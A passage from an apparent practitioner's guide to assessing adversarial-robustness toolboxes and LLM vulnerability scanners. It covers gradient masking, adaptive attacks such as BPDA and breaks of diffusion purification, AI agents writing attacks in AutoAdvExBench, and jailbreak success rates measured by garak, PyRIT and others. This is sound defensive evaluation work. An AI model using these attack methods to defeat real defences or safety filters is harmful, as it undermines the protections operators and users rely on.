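The model is no safer than before, because rounding leaves the input (0.2, 0.5) unchanged and it still scores −0.1. An attacker can find this input by applying the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). According to ART's documentation, the library does something similar by default when a preprocessing defence has no usable gradient, computing the gradient as if the defence left the input unchanged.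 This approximation works well for rounding but less well for a defence that changes the input a lot.

Some random defences add fresh noise to every input, so each gradient points in a slightly different direction and a single one may be useless. The attacker can compute many gradients and follow their average.

It can be a sign of masking when a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or when a black-box attack beats a white-box attack even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. The diverse ensemble in the table above, which combines three networks trained to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, shows the second sign. It kept 56.0% accuracy under FGSM, the same as the PGD-trained model. BIM reduced its accuracy to 12.2%, and NAttack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores, reduced it to 2.4%. The PGD-trained model kept almost the same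 accuracy under BIM and NAttack, 48.3% and 48.6%.

Masking may not explain the whole gap. BIM took only 20 steps, while NAttack could make up to 20,000 queries, so a longer BIM run might have closed some of it. The assessor still has to find out why the white-box result was too high.

It is also a bad sign if an attack succeeds less often with a larger perturbation budget, because the larger budget still allows every perturbation that the smaller one did. DEEPSEC reported this on MNIST, where attacks succeeded less often at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. In this case, the experiment could equally be at fault.

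The black-box check can fail on random defences. Under two black-box attacks, NES and SPSA, the random self-ensemble kept 79.7% and 78.7% accuracy, the highest of the study's eight CIFAR-10 models, so an assessor who ran only those attacks would have judged it the most robust. Both attacks estimate gradients from small differences in the scores, and the defence's random noise masked those differences. BIM with averaged gradients cut accuracy to 23.5%.

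TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients under certain settings, including some batch sizes and learning rates, according to a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that Talluri (2026) summarises in *AUTO-ART*. A user who trains a model with TRADES therefore can't rely on published figures for its robustness.

### Adaptive attacks

Since no list of signs catches every case of masking, the assessor has to attack the particular defence. An adaptive attack starts from how the defence is supposed to work and looks for a way around it. For a detector, the attacker can add the suspicion score to the objective:

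maximise L(θ, x′, y) − λ · D(x′)

Here D is the detector's score and λ is the weight given to avoiding detection. If λ is too small, the detector catches the attack, and if λ is too large, the attack fails to fool the model, so the attacker has to try several values.

A toolbox can supply the optimiser for this but not the idea.

Diffusion-based purification is a recent defence that required an adaptive attack. It preprocesses an image by adding noise and then using a diffusion model, the kind that generates pictures, to remove the noise step by step. This should also remove the attacker's changes. Its many steps make its gradients hard to compute, and it is random, so it combines both of the problems above.

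Talluri reports that *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) found two errors in earlier tests of diffusion-based purification. Those tests used incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps and often purified each image only once. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the claimed robustness collapsed. Talluri adds that a separate framework, DiffHammer, confirmed the result.

The number of draws matters because an attacker can often try again. If a purified adversarial image fools the model 30% of the time, a test with one draw counts it as a failed attack 70% of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance that all ten attempts fail is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A majority vote over many draws would stop this image, but Kassis and colleagues also broke the majority-vote versions, presumably by finding changes that fool the model on more than half of the draws.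 Talluri suggests at least 50 draws per image when testing such defences.

### Auto-ART's screening step

Auto-ART, which Talluri released in April 2026, is meant to detect masking automatically before the slow attacks start. It reportedly includes more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules, but the new part is its screening step, which computes two numbers.

The robustness diagnostic index (RDI) measures how well a model separates the classes in its last hidden layer. It takes the average distance between the centres of different classes, subtracts the average distance from examples to their own class centre, and divides the result by the first average. It runs quickly because it doesn't require an attack. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, RDI and AutoAttack produced similar rankings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order. But even the weakest of the ten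 had a robust accuracy of 43%, so the test doesn't show whether RDI can identify a model with no robustness. Talluri calibrated RDI's thresholds on the same ten models.

The second number, FOSC, is meant to detect masking. Talluri defines it as the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and flags values above 0.1. This is a strange test for masking, because the gradient in the rounding example is zero, so FOSC is zero and the model passes. The full version adds two more signals, a gap between white-box and black-box results and a gradient that changes under small noise, and flags a model if at least two of the three are present. The rounded model would probably still pass, because a gradient that is zero everywhere doesn't change under noise.

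The screening flagged the two least robust of the ten models. Talluri treats their low accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients, but a model can have low accuracy without masking its gradients.

Talluri ran the screening on 12 setups known to mask gradients, and it caught 92% of them, or about 11. He had chosen the FOSC threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 setups, so the figure doesn't show how well the screening works on new cases. It also doesn't support the headline claim that the screening correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of flagged configurations, because it leaves out false alarms. If the screening had also wrongly flagged 11 sound models, the detection rate would still be 92%, but half of the flags would be wrong.

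Another headline figure is a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. The detailed results give a different account:

| Comparison, averaged over ten models | Difference |
|---|---|
| From ℓ∞ accuracy to the average over norms | 12.3 points |
| From ℓ∞ accuracy to the worst norm | 23.5 points |
| From the average over norms to the worst norm | 11.2 points |

The gap between average and worst case is therefore 11.2 points. The 23.5-point figure is the drop when the attacker switches from ℓ∞ to the norm the model resists least, which was ℓ1 for the models with published profiles. This drop is still a useful warning for anyone who has tested only ℓ∞. Dong and colleagues found that robustness from ℓ∞ training carries over to ℓ2, and the drop suggests that it carries over much less well to ℓ1. The size of the drop depends on the budgets, though. No ℓ1 budget is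 naturally equal to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a larger ℓ1 budget would have produced a larger drop.

Auto-ART's overall security score repeats one of DEEPSEC's mistakes by averaging robustness over attacks. The score gives this average a weight of 0.4, ordinary accuracy 0.4 and certified robustness 0.2. An assessor who uses the framework should report worst-case robustness next to this score or instead of it.

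All of these results come from Talluri's single-author paper, whose experiments used only CIFAR-10. He acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibration for other data and models. The 92% is weak evidence until other researchers reproduce it on masked models not used to set the threshold. An assessor can start by adding a rounding step to an ordinary model and checking whether the screening flags it.

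### How far a machine can do this

Adaptive attacks take experts time to write. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can write them, using 75 defences of image classifiers. Of the 75, 51 are research code as published or reimplemented, and 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave an AI agent the code of each defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The agent succeeded if its altered images reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half of the original level.

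| Model behind the agent | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

(The paper also gives 9 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place.) The model that did better on the exercises did worse on the research code, so results on tidy examples are a poor guide to how well a model will do on real ones.

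The agent worked in four stages that mirror what a human expert does. It got the defended model running, made it differentiable, used an FGSM attack to check that the gradients were useful, and extended the attack to an iterative one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before any attack began. Sixteen defences used TensorFlow 1, an old version, and no agent broke any of them, mostly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Most of the other failures involved gradients. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one unrelated to the defence. It also never worked out how to repair defences that obscured their gradients.

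An attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so an assessor loses little by trying. Anyone can verify a success by running the altered images through the model. A success doesn't always settle whether the published defence is broken, because the researchers may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them. The models could also have seen, in training, successful attacks published against several of the defences, although giving the agent the attack paper didn't help much.

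These figures are for models from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Newer models should do better at the first stage, because the failures there are ordinary programming problems. It is harder to guess whether they are also better at recognising masked gradients, so the later stages would be the most informative part of a rerun.

An agent that fails and returns the images unchanged leaves the model's accuracy as it was, which averages 85.8% across the research defences and exercises. Someone who saw only that number might mistake it for robustness. An assessor who uses an agent should therefore record the stage it reached, and count a defence as tested only if the attack ran and its gradients were useful.

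## Judging usability, compatibility and maintenance

A sound attack still gives a wrong figure if the user sets it up badly, and most set-up mistakes make the model look safer than it is. "Easy to use" is too vague to compare, so an assessor can instead check which frameworks a toolbox supports, what its model wrapper needs, and how its attacks behave with default settings. The assessor can also check whether the documentation matches the code, which mistakes trigger an error message, how fast attacks run on a GPU, and whether the toolbox records the settings used.

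| | ART | Foolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn and several tree libraries | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX |
| Needed to wrap a PyTorch model | Model, loss function, input shape, number of classes | Model, input range |
| Format of the images | NumPy arrays | The framework's own tensors |
| Default ε for PGD | 0.3 | None |
| Default steps for PGD | 100, each of size 0.1 | 40, each of size ε/30 |
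| Default random start for PGD | No | Yes |

### One PGD test in two libraries

Suppose an assessor has a PyTorch model for CIFAR-10 that takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and returns ten class scores. The test is PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using 100 steps of 2/255 from one random starting point. After the imports, the ART version looks like this:

```python
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model, loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
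    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0, 1))
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
    max_iter=100, num_random_init=1)
x_adv = attack.generate(x, y)
robust_accuracy = np.mean(
    classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y)
```

The first statement wraps the model, the second configures the attack, and `generate` returns the altered images. The user then computes the accuracy. The optional `clip_values` argument sets the valid pixel range. Without it, PGD can push a white pixel from 1 to 1.03, a value no real image could contain.

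In Foolbox, the same test is shorter:

```python
model.eval()
fmodel = foolbox.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1))
attack = foolbox.attacks.LinfPGD(abs_stepsize=2/255, steps=100)
raw, clipped, fooled = attack(
    fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=[0.0, 8/255])
robust_accuracy = 1 - fooled.float().mean(dim=-1)
```

In Rauber and colleagues' example, the attack returns three things: its raw output, the same images constrained to the budget, and a grid of true/false values with one row per budget and one column per image. An image the model already gets wrong counts as fooled, so subtracting a row's average from 1 gives robust accuracy over all the images at that budget. The row for a budget of zero gives ordinary accuracy, which can be used to check the wrapper without a separate run.

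The two libraries should give nearly the same robust accuracy, with small differences caused by random starting points. If the results differ by several percentage points, there is a mistake in the set-up or a bug in one library's code.

The defaults cause trouble when a user changes only some of them. An ART user who sets ε to 8/255 but forgets the step size keeps the default step of 0.1. The allowed range of change for a pixel, from −8/255 to +8/255, is 0.063 wide, so every step moves each pixel to one edge of its range and the attack never tries values in between. Foolbox avoids this by making the default step a fraction of ε. It also has no default ε, so users have to choose a budget and are less likely to report one by accident.

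Copied examples need the same care. *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, the Torchattacks page on PyPI (the main index of Python packages), shows a PGD test in two lines without a wrapper. The test uses four steps, which is fine for showing the syntax but far too few for a robustness figure.

ART has another default that is easy to miss. If the user leaves out the true labels `y`, PGD uses the model's predictions instead. When the model already misclassifies an image, the attack then pushes the prediction away from the wrong class and sometimes into the right one. Suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools it on 450 of those, and 30 of the other 100 end up correct. Measured robust accuracy is then 48% instead of 45%.

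To run faster, Foolbox 3 replaced NumPy, which runs on the main processor, with calculations in the user's own framework. Rauber and colleagues describe it as much faster than Foolbox 1 and 2, but that comparison doesn't include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART has a PyTorch version of the PGD attack that also runs on the graphics processor.

Batch size may affect speed more than the choice of library does. ART's PGD processes 32 images at a time by default, so attacking 1,000 images for 100 steps takes 3,200 gradient computations. With batches of 250, it takes only 400, and although each is larger, a graphics processor usually finishes them sooner. Foolbox processes all the images the user passes in as one batch, and repeats the attack for each perturbation budget the user lists.

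ART's summary writer can log an attack's progress, such as the loss at each step, but it is off by default. In both libraries, recording the settings is mostly up to the user. Rauber and colleagues ask users to record the Foolbox version, the input samples, the attacks, any non-default settings, the criterion for success and the distance measure. The pixel range and any normalisation are worth recording too, because mistakes with them are among the hardest to spot afterwards.

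### Mistakes that raise no error

A common mistake is to set the attack budget for the wrong input range. A budget of ε = 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1 allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255. If the images still have values from 0 to 255 and the user enters the same ε, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.031 of a level, which is 1/255 of the intended change. In the two-feature classifier from the first section, dividing the budget of 0.3 by 255 would lower the score from 0.8 to only 0.796, instead of to −0.1. Robust accuracy is then almost equal to ordinary accuracy, which makes the model look very robust. The opposite mistake, using ε = 8 on pixels from 0 to 1, is usually noticed because the attack can replace the whole image and robust accuracy falls to about zero.

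Instructions written for older versions of Foolbox can lead a user to set the perturbation limit, ε, on the wrong scale. The 2017 version divided distances by the width of the input range, so 8/255 meant the same thing whether pixel values ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Foolbox 3 measures ε in the units of the input range the user declares, so the same limit is 8/255 on the first scale and 8 on the second.

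Foolbox catches some of these mistakes. Since version 3.3.3, its attacks check that inputs lie within the declared bounds, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. Images from 0 to 255 with `bounds=(0, 1)` therefore raise an error. The check misses an ε of 8/255 used with `bounds=(0, 255)` and images from 0 to 255, because the images are within the bounds.

One way normalisation can go wrong is by being applied twice. Many image models expect each colour channel to be normalised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which are usually 0.485 and 0.229 for the red channel of ImageNet. If the model already does this and the user also enters the values in the toolbox's wrapper, a red value of 0.8 becomes 1.38 and then 3.9, far above the correct maximum of 2.25 for pure red. The model then receives colours outside the range it was trained on and its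 accuracy on ordinary images drops, so the mistake is easy to find by checking that accuracy.

The other mistake, normalising the images in the data loader before the attack sees them, does not affect ordinary accuracy. It makes ε = 8/255 apply to the normalised values, so on the original scale the red channel can change by only 8 × 0.229, or about 1.8 levels. Foolbox's bounds check would fail because normalised values run from about −2 to 2.6, but a user can make it pass by declaring wider bounds. The remedy is to keep the images between 0 and 1 and specify the normalisation once, in the wrapper. Both libraries support this, and Foolbox has passed gradients through the normalisation correctly since version 0.9.0.

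Logits and probabilities are also easy to confuse. Logits are a model's raw class scores, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities that add up to 1. Both give the same predicted class, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal a mix-up, but it can greatly affect an attack. For example, AutoAttack uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio for confident models. If the logits are 20, 10 and 0 and the first class is correct, the ratio is (20 − 10) / (20 − 0) = 0.5. Lowering the first logit to 18 reduces the ratio to 0.44, indicating progress. If the ratio is computed from probabilities instead, it falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99966. That drop is nearly 200 times smaller, and rounding can erase it when the model is more confident. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss is less affected because it uses only the sign of the gradient, but it also fails once the gradient rounds to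 zero.

Library developers have also run into this. Foolbox 0.14.0 fixed a numerical problem with Keras models that return probabilities. CleverHans made its attacks handle the two kinds of output consistently after version 2.1.0, according to the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI.

| Mistake | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 255 | Unchanged | Far too high |
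| Images normalised before the attack, ε not adjusted | Unchanged | Too high |
| Normalisation applied twice | Falls | Meaningless |
| Probabilities where the attack expects logits | Unchanged | Possibly too high |
| Model left in training mode | Usually falls, may vary between runs | Unreliable |

Some networks randomly disable units in training mode, so the same input can produce different outputs. Foolbox warns users whenever they wrap a model that is in this mode.

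Two measurements reveal most of the mistakes in the table. The first is the model's ordinary accuracy through the wrapper, which should match its accuracy before wrapping. The second is the largest difference between an original image and its altered version, converted to brightness levels. This should be 8, because PGD nearly always uses its full budget somewhere in the image. If it is 0.03 or 1.8, the user knows which mistake to look for. Neither measurement detects a model that outputs probabilities instead of logits. To check for that, the user can print one row of the model's output and see whether it contains ten positive numbers that add up to 1, which would be probabilities.

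### Who is still looking after the code

| Library | Latest release | Support | Last activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 1.20.1, July 7, 2025 | TensorFlow 1 and MXNet dropped in 1.20.0 | About December 2025 |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, March 4, 2024 | Python 3.8 or later; tested with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 | 2024 |
| CleverHans | Version 4 series | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | 2023 |
| Torchattacks | 3.5.1, still the latest in May 2026 | PyTorch | No date available |

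IBM started ART and donated it to the Linux Foundation, but IBM's team still leads development. People still install ART, which had 27,716 downloads in a 30-day period in mid-2026, though that count includes repeated downloads by automated test systems.

Ecosyste.ms recorded 35 open issues for ART in May 2025, but issues include questions and feature requests as well as faults. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats* gives an average time to close an issue of almost two years over the project's life, but about a month for the year to July 2025. These averages aren't comparable if the second covers only issues opened during that year, since none of those could have taken more than a year to close. Bots, which typically just propose newer versions of other packages, opened 207 of the 372 recorded pull requests.

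Nicolae and colleagues' ART was the only popular toolbox that Owotogbe and colleagues classed as active in January 2026, and that status now looks uncertain. An automated check on June 9, 2026 found that ART's repository had gone 180 days without an update, exactly the limit Owotogbe and colleagues use for calling a project active.

The documentation has fallen behind the code too. ART 1.20.0 removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the tools and attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, but the documentation still listed both frameworks in June 2026. Someone with a TensorFlow 1 model could plan an assessment around ART and discover only at installation that the framework is no longer supported.

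ART also has security flaws in the component that runs inside Kubeflow, a system for machine-learning pipelines. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published on May 12, describes how this component loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so a malicious file can run any program on the tester's machine. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists two more flaws in the same component, and all three have a severity of 9.8 out of 10. They affect every version up to 1.20.1, which was still the newest in June 2026. An assessor who uses ART as an ordinary library, as in the test above, doesn't run this component, but anyone who does should keep untrusted people away from its files and settings.

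Foolbox is dormant by the 180-day rule, though it may well still work. It was tested with a PyTorch version from 2021, and Rauber and colleagues say only that newer versions should generally work. One person at a time seems to have handled its releases. Jonas Rauber's account published everything up to 3.3.1, and an account called zimmerrol published the three releases since then. That account presumably belongs to Roland Zimmermann, a co-author of the Foolbox 3 paper.

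Version numbers can be a poor guide to whether benchmark results are comparable. Under Foolbox's rules, a change in the third number means a fix that doesn't affect benchmark results, so any two 3.3.x versions should give comparable figures. But 3.3.1 contained a "serious bug fix" to the salt-and-pepper attack, and 3.3.3 corrected an attack that was named after the Adam optimiser but hadn't been using it. Both fixes sound as if they could alter results, so it is safer to record the full version number and compare models only under the same version.

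CleverHans is dormant too. The copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms points TensorFlow 1 users to version 3.1.0 or earlier. For someone who has to keep using a TensorFlow 1 model, one of those old releases may be the most practical option left.

A library can also become incompatible with other software. *ebtorch*, a collection of PyTorch tools, depends on Torchattacks, which requires version 2.25 of the common package requests, according to *ebtorch*'s PyPI page. The recommended version for *ebtorch* is 2.32.5 or later, so its installation instructions include a workaround. *ebtorch* also needs a version of AdverTorch available only from the source repository. The simplest precaution is to give each toolbox its own Python environment and save the list of installed versions with the results.

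### Testbeds and wrappers

Testbeds and wrappers save the assessor from keeping these records by hand. Dioptra, from NIST, is the best maintained. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, it runs experiments described in a text file, takes a snapshot of everything they use, and keeps the full history of experiments and their inputs. Users can control it from a web page and import existing Python packages as plugins. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports, citing a spokesperson, that Dioptra was in an early test state from 2022 until July 26, 2024. Version 1.1.0 was current in May 2026, and development was continuing.

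Dioptra takes more work to install than a library because it runs as several Docker containers (programs packaged with the software they need). That is too much work for one test of one model. Dioptra suits an organisation that tests many models and has to show months later how it got each result. User accounts work, but access controls were still described as "coming soon", which matters if several clients would share one installation.

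Armory had similar aims. Two Six Technologies built it for DARPA, the US military's research agency, as part of a research programme on deception attacks. One configuration file specified the whole test, and Armory ran it in a container with attacks from ART. DARPA (2021) said the programme was also working to develop ART further and make it a standard, so the end of the programme may have contributed to ART's slowdown.

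The original Armory is now dormant. It has a deprecation notice, its last update was on January 19, 2024 according to Ecosyste.ms, and 73 issues were open in August 2025. Its successor, armory-library, is a plain Python package that covers only evasion attacks. It tests a model first on ordinary data, then under attack, and then with a defence, and sends all its parameters and metrics to MLflow, a program for tracking experiments.

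The successor, *armory-library*, hardly looks healthier. Ecosyste.ms dates its last update to July 14, 2025, and lists three contributors in the preceding year, 61 downloads in a month, and a dependency file that requires exactly ART 1.15.1. If that requirement still applies, users can't get any later ART fixes.

Counterfit, from Microsoft, lets users run attacks from several libraries with one set of commands. The user defines the model as a target once and can then run any attack that suits its data type. The *Counterfit* README lists 19 attacks for text, 50 for images and 13 for tables, which add up to the 82 that Owotogbe and colleagues report. But all 13 table attacks also appear on the image list, and 31 of the image attacks are everyday edits, such as rotating a picture or pasting an emoji on it. That leaves 38 distinct attacks in the usual sense.

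The toolbox's installation instructions use Python 3.8, which stopped getting security fixes in October 2024. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 24 open issues and no code updates since October 4, 2023. Owotogbe and colleagues give 2025 as the year of its last commit but don't class it as active, so any new work probably happened between March and July of that year. The toolbox is hard to recommend for a new assessment.

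Even a well-maintained testbed guarantees only that others can repeat the test. If the configuration file sets ε = 8/255 but pixel values range from 0 to 255, every rerun will produce the same wrong result.

### What practitioners report

There seems to be no published controlled usability study that measures people's time and errors on the same task with different toolboxes. Claims that one toolbox is simpler than another come mostly from the toolboxes' developers and from reviewers' impressions.

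The closest evidence comes from Microsoft, which surveyed 28 organisations, including large companies, governments and small businesses, before it released Counterfit in 2021. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Windows Central's *Microsoft open-sources tool that helps secure AI and machine learning* reported this as "many organizations", and a sample of 28 can support little more than that. Microsoft also had an interest in the finding, because it was announcing a tool to fill the gap. ART, Foolbox and CleverHans were all freely available by then, so the organisations may not have known about them, may have tried them and given up, or may have needed something different.

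A team can get more relevant evidence in an afternoon by having two engineers who haven't used either library independently run the PGD test above on the team's own model, one with ART and the other with Foolbox. Whether they get the same number matters more than how long they take.

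## Comparing testing tools for language models

An attack on a classifier changes an input by a measured amount and succeeds when the label changes. Neither part applies well to a language model. Someone who wants a chatbot to help with a crime can write any prompt, even one that doesn't resemble an ordinary prompt. There is no agreed norm for measuring how far such a prompt is from a harmless one, so an assessor can't set a perturbation budget. The word-substitution attacks in TextAttack don't solve this problem, because they try to preserve the meaning of a text that already has a correct label.

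*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contrasts classification, where robustness is simple to assess, with open-ended text, which complicates the assessment. A chatbot's reply has no class label to check. The model may refuse, refuse and then help anyway, or agree and give instructions that wouldn't work, so somebody has to decide which replies count as successful attacks.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. For this reason, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which used the scanner garak to test six models, sent each prompt three times. Three tries still miss many prompts that work only occasionally. A prompt that works 10% of the time has only a 27% chance of working at least once in three tries.

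### How a scanner works

Scanners share a simple design, which *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes as a collection of attackers paired with evaluators. The attacker supplies a prompt, the model under test replies, and the evaluator decides whether the attack succeeded. The scanner then reports the results. In NVIDIA's garak, the attackers are called probes and the evaluators are called detectors. A third part, the generator, connects garak to the model, and users can extend the tool with plugins, according to *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025).

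Some attackers send fixed prompts from a stored list. Every model gets the same test, which makes results easy to repeat and compare. But the prompts are not tailored to the application, and a developer can train a model to refuse those particular prompts without making it safer in general.

Other attackers use a second language model to generate prompts during the test. This model can tailor its prompts to a description of the application. In a multi-turn attack, it also uses each reply to write the next message, and continues until it reaches its goal or a set limit. The test is more realistic, but the prompts differ between runs, so a change in the success rate may come from the attacker rather than the model under test. The attacker model also has to write attack prompts without refusing. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) mentions using uncensored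 versions of powerful models for this.

Evaluators fall into similar groups. A string-matching evaluator searches the reply for certain words or patterns, such as a phrase that usually signals a refusal. It is fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect, but it doesn't account for context. A model-based evaluator, often called a judge, is a language model that classifies the reply. It can handle unexpected wording, but it can also misapply its instructions.

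### Four scanners and four models

Brokman and his colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran an early hands-on comparison in the second half of 2024. They tested garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard, from the company of the same name. garak mostly uses fixed prompts and string matching. CyberSecEval checks the code a model writes against pattern-matching rules from Meta's security experts. PyRIT relies on language models for attack and evaluation, and Giskard combines both approaches.

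Each scanner attacked Command R, LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, with more than 5,000 prompts in all. The researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to measure how often the evaluators were wrong. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's results for the four models, and the last column gives what the paper calls the evaluator's margin of error.

| Scanner | Attack category | Prompts | Average success rate | Lowest to highest | Evaluator error |
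|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 56.5% | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 46.3% | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 20.0% | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 66.9% | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 13.5% | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 26.0% | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 23.1% | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
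| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 25.5% | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 14.2% | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 47.9% | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

A jailbreak is meant to make the model ignore its restrictions. Gradient-based attacks use text optimised with a model's gradients. Context and continuation attacks are meant to draw out biased or otherwise unacceptable text. The code generation category covers requests for malicious code and tests for insecure code.

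Results depended more on the scanner than on the model being tested. The measured success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-4o was 55% with garak, 48.6% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 7.8% with Giskard. A company that ran only Giskard would therefore have thought GPT-4o much safer than one that ran only garak.

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak has the most effective attacks. The attack success rates don't quite support this, because each scanner used its own prompts and definition of success. In one garak test, the evaluator looks for a marker showing that the model has taken on a persona named in the prompt. The researchers counted a reply with this marker as a successful attack, even though it only promised to be careful about safety. An attack that has to extract harmful instructions will have a lower success rate, even if it is just as well designed.

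Overall rates also depend on the mix of prompts. garak's four rates for GPT-4o average 45%, but pooling all its prompts gives 24%, because 2,852 of the 3,947 belong to the category with the lowest success rate. PyRIT's multi-turn results come from just 20 prompts, so each prompt accounts for five percentage points.

### Why evaluators get it wrong

The highest evaluator error in the table is garak's, at 26.4% for context and continuation attacks on Command R. According to the paper, the evaluator missed 37% of the successful attacks. The error rate in everyday use could be higher, because the researchers left ambiguous replies out of the labelled set, and an evaluator is most likely to get those wrong.

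Brokman and colleagues describe several of the mistakes:

- A string-matching rule took the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, but the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content.
- Another rule missed a success because the reply left out a colon.
- A judge read a reply that contained both a refusal and a harmful answer, recognised the harmful part, and still passed the reply because it contained a refusal.
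- Giskard, which can generate a list of safety requirements for each test, invented a requirement to offer users a way to report problems. Its judge then failed a model that had correctly refused to help with hacking.

Most of these errors make a model look safer than it is, but the Giskard error makes it look less safe, so an assessor can't assume that every error overstates its safety.

The very small errors in the table are probably misprints. garak's error for gradient-based attacks is listed as between 0.05% and 0.2%, but the labelled set contains only 60 examples for that category, so a single mistake would give an error of 1.7%. Perhaps the researchers entered fractions as percentages, which would make the range 5% to 20%. Brokman and colleagues call PyRIT's evaluator the most reliable, and in the printed figures its simple average error is 8.1%, compared with 8.8% for Giskard's. If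 the values below 1% are fractions, the averages become 12.3% for PyRIT and 11.2% for Giskard, which reverses their order.

### Correcting the success rate

An assessor who knows how often an evaluator makes each kind of mistake can correct the success rate with a simple formula. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate from an imperfect test how common a condition is, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

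Write θ for the true success rate, p for the rate the evaluator reports, s for the share of real successes it catches, and f for the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged replies are a mixture of real successes and false alarms:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a scanner reports a success rate of 20%. Its evaluator catches 63% of real successes, as garak's did in its worst category, and counts 5% of failures as successes, an illustrative figure. The true rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05), or about 26%. In 1,000 attempts with 259 real successes, the evaluator would catch 163 of them and count 37 of the 741 failures as successes, for a total of 200, matching the reported 20%.

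With this evaluator, the reported rate is too low when the true rate is above about 12% and too high when it is below. Few attacks succeed against safe models, so most of what the evaluator flags may be false alarms. For example, a reported rate of 8% gives a corrected rate of about 5%.

The corrected rate also depends on f, the share of failures that the evaluator wrongly flags as successes. If f is 10% instead of 5%, the corrected rate for the reported 20% is 19% rather than 26%. An assessor who knows only that an evaluator misses 37% of successes therefore can't tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low.

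The assessor has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the 20% comes from 1,000 attempts and the assessor has labelled 100 real successes and 100 real failures. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 34%. Ignoring the evaluator's errors gives a much narrower interval, roughly 17.5% to 22.5%, which excludes the best estimate of 26%.

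Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a few replies of each kind, perhaps ten, and using the results to decide where further labels would help most. In this example, uncertainty about f contributes more than uncertainty about s, so the assessor should devote most of the remaining effort to failed attacks.

The formula works badly for weak evaluators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when s − f is small, because any error in the numerator is then divided by a number close to zero. The paper also notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each model.

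### Judges under attack

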